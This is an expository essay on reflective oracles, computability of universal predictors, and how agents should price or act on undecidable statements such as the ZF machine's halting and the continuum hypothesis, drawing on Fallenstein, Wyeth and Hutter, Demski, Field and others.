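Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano designed an oracle that can assign the missing probability, although they were solving a different problem. If two players in a game try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation of them, and so on, so neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), they let both players consult the oracle instead. It answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with a probability above p?", where M may consult the same oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

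The random answers prevent a paradox. Let D be a machine that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

- If D outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, the oracle must always answer "yes". But then D always outputs 0.
- If D outputs 1 with a probability below 1/2, the oracle must always answer "no". But then D always outputs 1.

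D must therefore output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle must answer "yes" half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such machines at once.

Later versions also cover machines that may never finish. The two-coin program prints 1 with probability 1/4, and adding all the missing probability would raise this to 1/2, so the oracle must act as if the probability of 1 were some number q between 1/4 and 1/2. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show how to find q by repeatedly halving the range. A machine first asks the oracle whether q is above 3/8, then tests the middle of each remaining interval. The completed probabilities always add up to 1, and a machine with access to the oracle can calculate them to any accuracy.

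The choice of q is partly arbitrary. For a machine that loops forever without consulting the oracle, q can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also point out that an oracle may give different answers for two machines with the same output probabilities.

The oracle also fills only one gap at a time, so in the perilous environment it would replace a silence with a reward and the interaction would continue. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2 and the environment's program treats every later step in the same way, the value of always taking action 2 is between 3/2 and 2, depending on the oracle. This approach suits a faulty model better than an environment where the agent could really die.

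### Why the oracle cannot decide halting

An oracle can answer questions about what machines output without being able to solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine simulates Antihydra and outputs 1 if Antihydra halts. If Antihydra halts, the oracle's value q must be 1. If Antihydra never halts, the machine outputs nothing, so q can be any number, including 1. One oracle might give 0.1 and another 0.9, so q is not a credence that Antihydra halts.

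A more elaborate question wouldn't help in general. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that there is a reflective oracle whose answer probabilities a program can estimate in the limit, though we can't tell how close the estimates are at any stage. Suppose a machine could use this oracle to decide whether any given program halts.

1. The machine could work out each answer probability to within 1/3. For one stage after another, it would ask whether the estimates ever move by more than a small amount after that stage. Each of these is a halting question.
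2. We could then build a version of D that calculates the oracle's answer to the question about itself instead of asking for it, and still does the opposite.
3. This version makes no random choices, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. The oracle must therefore give a definite and correct answer, but the machine does the opposite of that answer, which is a contradiction.

### Learning from a model of some of the bits

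Reflective oracles help with the repeated-symbol pattern that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses that a fixed oracle completes. A partial model gives lower and upper limits for the probability that the next bit is 1. For a repeated bit, both limits equal the previous bit. Where the model makes no prediction, the limits are 0 and 1.

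Kusum compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. If the predictor gives 0.3 and the model allows only 0.5 to 0.6, the copy gives 0.5. The copy doesn't change predictions already within the limits. A machine with access to the oracle can calculate the predictor's probabilities, so the corrected copy is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. The predictor's total log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens, can therefore exceed the copy's by at most a fixed amount. If the model's limits are correct, each prediction outside them adds to this excess on average, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

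The expected sum of the squared errors is at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2. K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the model's limits, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model. If K + C were 100, for example, the predictor would miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 an average of at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence.

The result also covers rules that give a bit a probability, such as "this bit is 1 with probability 0.7". Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether the rescaled Solomonoff predictor can learn such rules. Kusum's proof depends on the oracle, so it does not settle that question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's.

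### What a program can calculate

None of the four treatments gives a universal predictor that a program can compute exactly. They differ in how well a program can approximate the quantities involved. In some cases it can produce lower bounds that rise towards the correct value, and in others only estimates that may move up or down before they settle.

| Quantity | Best available approximation |
|---|---|
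| Probability of a string in Solomonoff's mixture | Rising lower bounds |
| Probability of the next symbol, with or without Solomonoff's rescaling | Estimates that eventually settle |
| Measure mixture | For some universal machines, not even estimates that settle |
| Worst-case value, for suitable non-negative payoffs | Rising lower bounds |
| Value under the death reading, if rewards can be negative | In general, no rising lower bounds |
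| Answers of a suitable reflective oracle | Estimates that eventually settle |

The result for the measure mixture comes from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and Hutter prove the result for worst-case values. Their proof requires payoffs to depend less and less on the distant future, which also rules out some payoffs that have no best policy.

Rising lower bounds are of limited use for choosing between actions. If the bounds have reached 0.9 for one action and 0.7 for another, the second may still turn out to be better. Wyeth and Hutter point out that existing methods for approximating AIXI need only estimates that converge, so rising lower bounds don't directly improve them.

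Anyone who uses these estimates has to stop and act. Sterkenburg argues that this undermines the claim that the ideal predictor is within reach. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no program can make that decision, we can approximate the predictor without knowing how to use it.

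## Choosing when the payoff depends on an unsettled statement

An agent may have a definite credence in a statement, such as 20% that the ZF machine halts, without knowing whether that number should affect its choices. According to one argument, it shouldn't if the statement is undecidable, because nobody ever settles a bet on such a statement and so the credence makes no difference to what anyone wins or loses.

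### Bets that nobody can settle

Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities as betting prices, counted something as an event only if both sides of a bet had agreed in advance what would verify or disprove it. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, turned this condition into a theorem. They call a sentence a "fact" if the bettor's information already decides it. It is an "event" if it is still open but the bettor could learn the answer, whichever way it turns out. It is "inaccessible" if the bettor could never learn the answer.

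For example, "It will rain in Russell Square tomorrow" is an event. An inaccessible sentence might state exactly how many raindrops fell there last winter. By the theorem, a coherent bookmaker must price a fact at its truth value and an inaccessible sentence at 0. Anyone who paid more than 0 for a ticket on the raindrops would be certain to lose the money. The same reasoning applies to the negation, so both tickets are priced at 0 and neither price measures how likely its sentence is. Flaminio and colleagues conclude that some probabilities have no bearing on decisions.

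They also discuss the sentence "This machine will stop". In this example, bettors could see the machine stop but could never learn that it runs forever, because the halting problem is undecidable. The sentence is then neither an event nor inaccessible, and the theory gives it no price. This reasoning doesn't hold for every machine, because a one-line proof shows that `while true: continue` never stops. The example fits the ZF machine better, at least for someone who accepts no axioms beyond ZF.

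The idleness argument also has a practical form. Whether an efficient algorithm could break a cipher for keys of every length could be undecidable, but the cipher's users only need to know whether a program of a certain size could break the keys they actually use in the time an attacker has. A finite calculation would settle that, although it would be far too long to carry out.

One reply is that a reasoner usually can't tell which statements are undecidable. If a program could always tell whether PA leaves a statement undecided, we could find out whether PA proves any given statement. We would run the program first and, if PA decides the statement, list theorems until the statement or its negation turned up. No program can determine provability in PA for every statement, so no program can apply the rule "ignore undecidable statements" correctly in every case. Until Claude proved the Riemann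 hypothesis in November 2026, it might have been undecidable for all anyone knew, as the question of whether Antihydra halts still might be. Anyone who had set the Riemann hypothesis aside for that reason would have had no view on the conclusions of the many published theorems that assume it.

Undecidable statements also have consequences that people can check. If the ZF machine never halts, it won't halt within the next million steps, and nobody will find a contradiction in ZF this century. Someone with a coherent credence of 99% that the machine never halts must give each of these consequences at least 99%, and people can settle bets on them. The credence that it never halts is therefore useful, though perhaps not essential, since a logical inductor learns to expect no halt within any computable time limit without becoming sure that the machine never halts.

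The idleness argument also assumes that an agent cares only about payments. Someone might want a species never to die out, although no one can ever confirm that it never will. Their choice between two ways of protecting the species then depends on how likely each is to work forever, even if no payment is at stake.

### A ticket on the ZF machine

Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction halts. Whether an agent should buy the ticket depends on how the agent handles an event that may never happen.

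An agent with a fixed credence c that the machine halts values the ticket at $10 × c, and buys it if c is above 0.10. Suppose the agent is a logical inductor whose price for "the ZF machine halts" has settled at 0.20, which the theorems allow, so the ticket seems to be worth $2. If ZF is consistent and someone offers a new ticket every day, the agent will have spent $1,000 after 1,000 days and received nothing, and it will never find a proof in PA that the tickets are worthless.

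The agent's credence in halting by any given date approaches 0, so all of the 0.20 is credence in nonstandard models, where the payment comes later than any date we can name.

Multiplying $10 by the credence isn't the mistake. Someone who seriously gave a 20% chance to an actual contradiction in ZF would give the same chance to the machine halting after some ordinary number of steps. The ticket would be a good purchase for that person if they didn't mind how long the payment took.

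An agent that does mind the delay might discount payments at 5% a year. It would then value $10 received in n years at $10/1.05^n, which falls below $1 after about 47 years. A machine that takes a billion steps per second takes about 1.5 × 10^18 steps in that time. If proofs use 100 different symbols, the machine would barely get past strings of nine symbols, even if it could test each string in one step. No contradiction in ZF is that short. So the ticket is worth less than $1 to this agent even if it is certain that ZF is inconsistent.

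The result depends on who has to find the contradiction. If the ticket pays as soon as anyone shows that the machine would halt, a mathematician could trigger the payment early by finding the contradiction before the machine does. Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system without listing proofs. A payment one year from now is worth $9.52 today, so the agent should buy this version if it thinks the probability of a discovery next year is above about 10.5%.

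An agent searches for a ZF proof, up to some length limit, that the machine halts or that it never halts. If ZF is consistent and proves no false statement about halting, the search fails whatever the limit, and the agent takes its default action. If the default is to keep the dollar, the agent does well, but not because of anything the search found.

With the same ticket on other machines, the agents would act as follows:

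| Agent | `while true: continue` | ZF machine, if ZF is consistent | Antihydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credence | Refuses | Buys if the credence is above 0.10 | Refuses, unless it puts the chance of a hidden pattern above 0.10 |
| Discounts late payment | Refuses | Refuses if the machine itself has to reach the halt | Refuses on the same condition |
| Stops at a proof-length limit | Refuses once it finds the proof | Follows its default | Follows its default unless it finds a proof |

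The discounting agent doesn't need the coin model to be sure about Antihydra. After 275 billion rule steps, the counter a is above 2^37, and it can fall by at most 1 per rule step. The machine therefore can't halt for at least another 137 billion rule steps, each of which now takes an enormous number of machine steps.

Discounting also makes the ticket's value easier to calculate. The agent can ignore all payments after the first 95 years, because together they add less than 10 cents. Without discounting there is no such cut-off, because a payment after a trillion years is still worth $10. Discounting makes sense for money, but it is harder to justify for someone who only wants to know whether mathematics rests on consistent axioms.

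### When waiting is always better

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent that doesn't discount has no best policy. At each step, the agent can wait or act. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it receives no other reward. Acting first at step 2 gives 0.5, at step 10 gives 0.9, and at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Whatever step the agent chooses, acting one step later would have given more, but if it always waits, it gets 0.

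They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities still possible after its first n steps both approach the utility of that history as n grows.

In the example, the condition fails for the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has utility 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still get a reward as close to 1 as it likes, so the upper limit stays at 1 instead of approaching 0.

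With a continuous utility function, a best policy always exists. The idea is easiest to see when the agent has finitely many actions at each step and knows their results:

1. Take a sequence of plans whose values get closer and closer to the highest value that any plan could approach.
2. Infinitely many of these plans start with the same action. Of those, infinitely many also share a second action, and so on.
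3. Combine the shared actions into one plan. By continuity, its value equals the highest value from step 1.

If we try this with the plans "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on, the shared action is always "wait". So the combined plan is to wait forever, and its value is 0 instead of 1.

Discounted totals are continuous as long as the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, because the distant future can then change the total only slightly. If the agent values the reward 1% less for each step of delay, steps 10 and 11 are equally good, worth about 0.81 each, and every other step is worse. An agent that doesn't want to discount can settle for a plan that is good enough, such as acting at step 1,000, which gives up at most 0.001.

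A continuous payoff guarantees a best policy, but some choices with discontinuous payoffs have one too. The undiscounted ticket on the ZF machine has a discontinuous payoff, because a run that never halts pays nothing, even though, however long it had run, it could still have halted and paid $10. But the buyer has only two options, so one of them is best, or they tie if the credence is exactly 0.10.

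### Preferences without complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent can have discontinuous preferences. Demski criticises a view called "reductive utility" in the post, which holds that an agent's preferences come from a function that gives a number to each world, where a world is a complete description of how the universe could be. The view also requires that a program can calculate this number to any accuracy.

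The last requirement implies continuity. A program must produce its estimate after reading finitely many facts about a world, so all the other facts together can make only a small difference.

Demski's main example is an agent that can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, regardless of the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string such as 0001000…, where the 1 marks the day of the push. A program that reads the string can print 10 when it reaches a 1. If the string is all zeros, the program never reads enough to justify printing −10, because a 1 could still follow any finite number of zeros. So no program computes this utility function, even though the preferences are easy to understand.

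Demski's alternative draws on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. In their framework, an agent gives a probability P and a desirability V to events, such as "I push the button on Tuesday". It doesn't have to start from complete worlds, and it can always describe an event in more detail. If A and B exclude each other and "A or B" has a positive probability, then

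V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This is the ordinary rule for averages, but it applies directly to events, so nobody has to evaluate an infinite string first. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Each day without a push makes it less likely that one will ever come:

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Desirability of the situation |
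|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

A program can easily calculate every entry. Pushing the button at once has a desirability of 10, so an agent that compares its options pushes it immediately.

Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent updates its expected values directly and has no utility function. Demski points out that if waiting brings some benefit, this agent could still put off pushing the button forever while remaining confident that it will push it one day. That belief is coherent for the same reason that belief in nonstandard numbers is. The logical inductor that keeps buying tickets on the ZF machine makes a similar mistake, since it also bets on an event that never happens.

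In the discussion of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, calls discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated, and notes that they may leave an agent without a best policy. Demski replies that the aim is to allow every preference that nobody can exploit, to avoid excluding preferences humans may have. If no best policy exists, Demski would look for a limit on how much the agent loses.

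Kosoy also doubts that the expected values are usually as easy to calculate as in the table. Suppose someone picks a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button is pushed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability that the button is pushed on any given day. But the probability that it is ever pushed is Chaitin's Ω, which no program can compute, so no program can compute the desirability of this situation. A logical inductor would give an estimate, but the estimate would be too high in the limit, because every program that really halts also halts in all the nonstandard models, and in some of those models other programs halt too.

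Another commenter, zulupineapple, suggests replacing the infinite strings with two worlds, "pushed" and "not pushed", which makes the utility function trivial to compute. Demski answers that the agent sees only whether the button goes down on a given day, and two worlds are too few to represent those observations. The two-world model also moves the difficulty from the utility to the probability, because the agent still has to estimate how likely a push is.

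The disagreement is partly about one rule of probability. In the usual theory, the probability of "a push on some day" must equal the sum of the probabilities for day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. Demski notes that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't require this, because an agent can't check infinitely many credences. Dropping the rule gives an agent enough freedom to value an endless future. But it also lets the agent give the ZF machine a 20% chance of halting while giving each particular step a chance of 0, and so pay for a ticket that never pays.

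### Does the continuum hypothesis have an answer?

So far we have assumed that each statement is true or false, even if nobody will ever know which. Some people deny this for the continuum hypothesis (CH), which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878. Cantor had proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. CH is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC can't refute CH, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove it either.

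Gödel nevertheless thought that CH was either true or false. On this view, the axioms describe sets incompletely, and mathematicians should look for better ones. Gödel expected the better axioms to refute CH.

Solomon Feferman argued in 2011 that CH is not a definite mathematical problem. CH is about all sets of real numbers, and he thought the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set was too vague to give every question about such sets an answer. He also thought that making the idea precise would change what those questions are about. He did consider the natural numbers definite.

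Feferman also proposed a formal test for whether a statement is definite. The test uses ordinary logic for the natural numbers, but intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" isn't automatically true, for the universe of sets. A statement A counts as definite if the resulting theory proves "A or not A". Feferman conjectured that a theory of this kind that treats the real numbers as a definite collection would not prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. The result won't persuade someone who thinks that arbitrary sets of real numbers are definite too, and who would therefore allow ordinary logic from the start.

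Joel David Hamkins defends a "multiverse" view, in which there are many legitimate concepts of set, each with its own universe, and CH is true in some universes and false in others. Cohen's method of forcing extends a universe by adding new sets. From any universe, set theorists can use it to reach one where CH holds and another where it fails. Hamkins regards this detailed knowledge as the answer to whether CH is true. He argues that if someone proposed a new axiom that settled CH, set theorists would already know universes where the axiom was false, and would regard those universes as perfectly legitimate.

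### Credences that add up to less than 1

If CH has an answer we don't know, credences in CH and "not CH" should add up to 1. It is less clear what to believe if CH has no answer. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, proposes keeping ordinary logic but changing the rule for credences. "CH or not CH" still has credence 1, but the credences in CH and in "not CH" may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the degree to which someone regards CH as indeterminate.

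Field derives such credences from ordinary probabilities over three cases. For example:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| CH is determinately true | 0.2 |
| CH is determinately false | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.7 |

The credence in any statement is the probability that it is determinately true. This gives 0.2 for CH and 0.1 for "not CH", which together fall 0.7 short of 1. "CH or not CH" gets 1, because it is a law of logic and so determinately true in all three cases. Someone who is certain that CH is indeterminate gives both CH and "not CH" a credence of 0. Field regards the original probabilities as a mathematical device and thinks only the resulting credences describe the person's beliefs.

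The proposal is meant to distinguish a hidden answer from a missing one. Field's example of a hidden answer is a detail of the inside of a black hole, a fact we may never be able to discover. By contrast, if we know everything about the finances of someone who is borderline rich, there is nothing left to discover. Field thinks the size of the set of real numbers is like the second example. Mathematicians whose credences in CH and "not CH" add up to 1 will ask which is true and look for evidence. Those who follow Field will think talk of evidence is misguided and both possibilities are worth developing.

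The main objection to Field's proposal is that someone who sells tickets at the prices set by such credences loses money whichever answer is right, as Dietz points out in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*. In the example, the seller collects 30 cents for the two tickets together but must pay $1 on one of them, since either CH or "not CH" is true, and so loses 70 cents.

A defender of Field could reply that nobody will ever settle these bets, so the seller never has to pay. Dietz answers that even if the betting argument doesn't apply here, that is no reason to adopt Field's rule, and we still need to know what these credences measure. The reply would also excuse incoherent prices for every undecidable statement, whether or not it has a truth value. For example, "The ZF machine halts" is undecidable for someone who relies only on ZF. We may never settle a bet on it, but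 most people think it is either true or false.

We could avoid the loss by changing the tickets. If each ticket pays only when its statement is determinately true, neither pays in the third case, and 20 and 10 cents are fair prices. But these prices reflect the ordinary probabilities of "CH is determinately true" and "CH is determinately false", so they give us no reason to think that credences in CH itself should break the usual rule.

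Dietz also shows that the shortfall doesn't always match a person's credence that a statement is indeterminate. It can be indeterminate whether something is a borderline case. Dietz constructs two statements that both have credence 0, as do their negations, so the shortfall is the same for both. But Field's rule gives credence 1 to the claim that the first statement is indeterminate and credence 0 to the claim that the second is.

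*Indeterminacy and Triviality* examines the principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true. A betting argument supports this principle, since someone who is certain of a claim would normally be willing to bet on it at any odds. But together with a few modest assumptions, the principle implies that anyone who is certain a claim is indeterminate must reject that claim completely, as on Field's view. This is hard to accept if we think the claim that a borderline tall person is tall deserves a middling credence.

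### Acting when there is no fact of the matter

Having a credence of 0 in both answers isn't enough to determine what to do. J. Robert G. Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) considers people who must choose even though it is indeterminate what their choice will lead to. In one case, it is indeterminate whether the person choosing will survive to enjoy the results.

For example, suppose you are about to have a drastic brain operation, and it is indeterminate whether the patient who wakes up will be you. You care only about yourself, and you can save your money for the patient, spend it now, or do half of each:

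| Choice | If the patient is you | If the patient isn't you |
|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 10 | 0 |
| Spend everything | 0 | 10 |
| Split the money | 7 | 7 |

If the question had an answer you didn't know, and you gave each possibility a probability of 1/2, splitting the money would be best because it is worth 7, while each of the other choices is worth 5 on average. Field's credences of 0 lead to the same choice if we combine them with the worst-case rule that Wyeth and Hutter use for missing probability, since splitting guarantees 7 and the other choices guarantee nothing.

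Williams's theory gives a different result. You resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, by deciding to treat the patient as you or as someone else, and then do whatever is best on that assumption. Splitting the money isn't best on either assumption, so you don't split it. Your decision also binds you later. If you spent everything because you decided the patient wouldn't be you, you can't decide the next day that the patient will be you and buy health insurance for them.

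This explains how someone can act sensibly when no fact settles the question, but choosing at random seems reckless when the stakes are high, and preferring to split the money doesn't seem to be a mistake. A supporter of Williams can answer that hedging makes sense only when one of the outcomes will really happen and we don't know which.

Mathematicians can make a similar choice about CH with little downside. Field notes that they may use one assumption about the real numbers in one application and another elsewhere, as long as they keep the two apart.

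### Why halting is usually thought to be different

A machine's table fixes what happens at every step. "The machine halts" means that one of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on is its last. That claim involves only ordinary numbers and simple calculations, whereas CH involves arbitrary infinite sets.

If a machine's halting is independent of PA or ZF, the machine runs forever, and any theory that proves it halts is wrong. The independence of CH from ZFC doesn't similarly show that either answer to CH is wrong.

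Forcing, the method that makes CH true in one universe and false in another, doesn't change which machines halt. It adds new sets but no new natural numbers, so a machine halts in the larger universe if and only if it halts in the original one. Someone can therefore agree with Feferman that CH has no definite answer and still think that the ZF machine either halts or doesn't.

The argument assumes that "finitely many steps" has a definite meaning. Hamkins questions this and has proposed that the natural numbers of any universe look nonstandard from some other universe. Field suggested in a 1998 essay that the physical world might fix the meaning. If time goes on forever and no moment is infinitely far away, "finitely many" could mean "no more than the number of seconds until some future moment". Whether a statement about arithmetic has a truth value would then depend partly on physics, which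 many mathematicians would find strange.

The buyer who discounts late payments doesn't need to resolve this. The ticket on the ZF machine is worth its price only if the machine halts within about 47 years, and Hamkins's doubts don't apply to what a machine does in that time.
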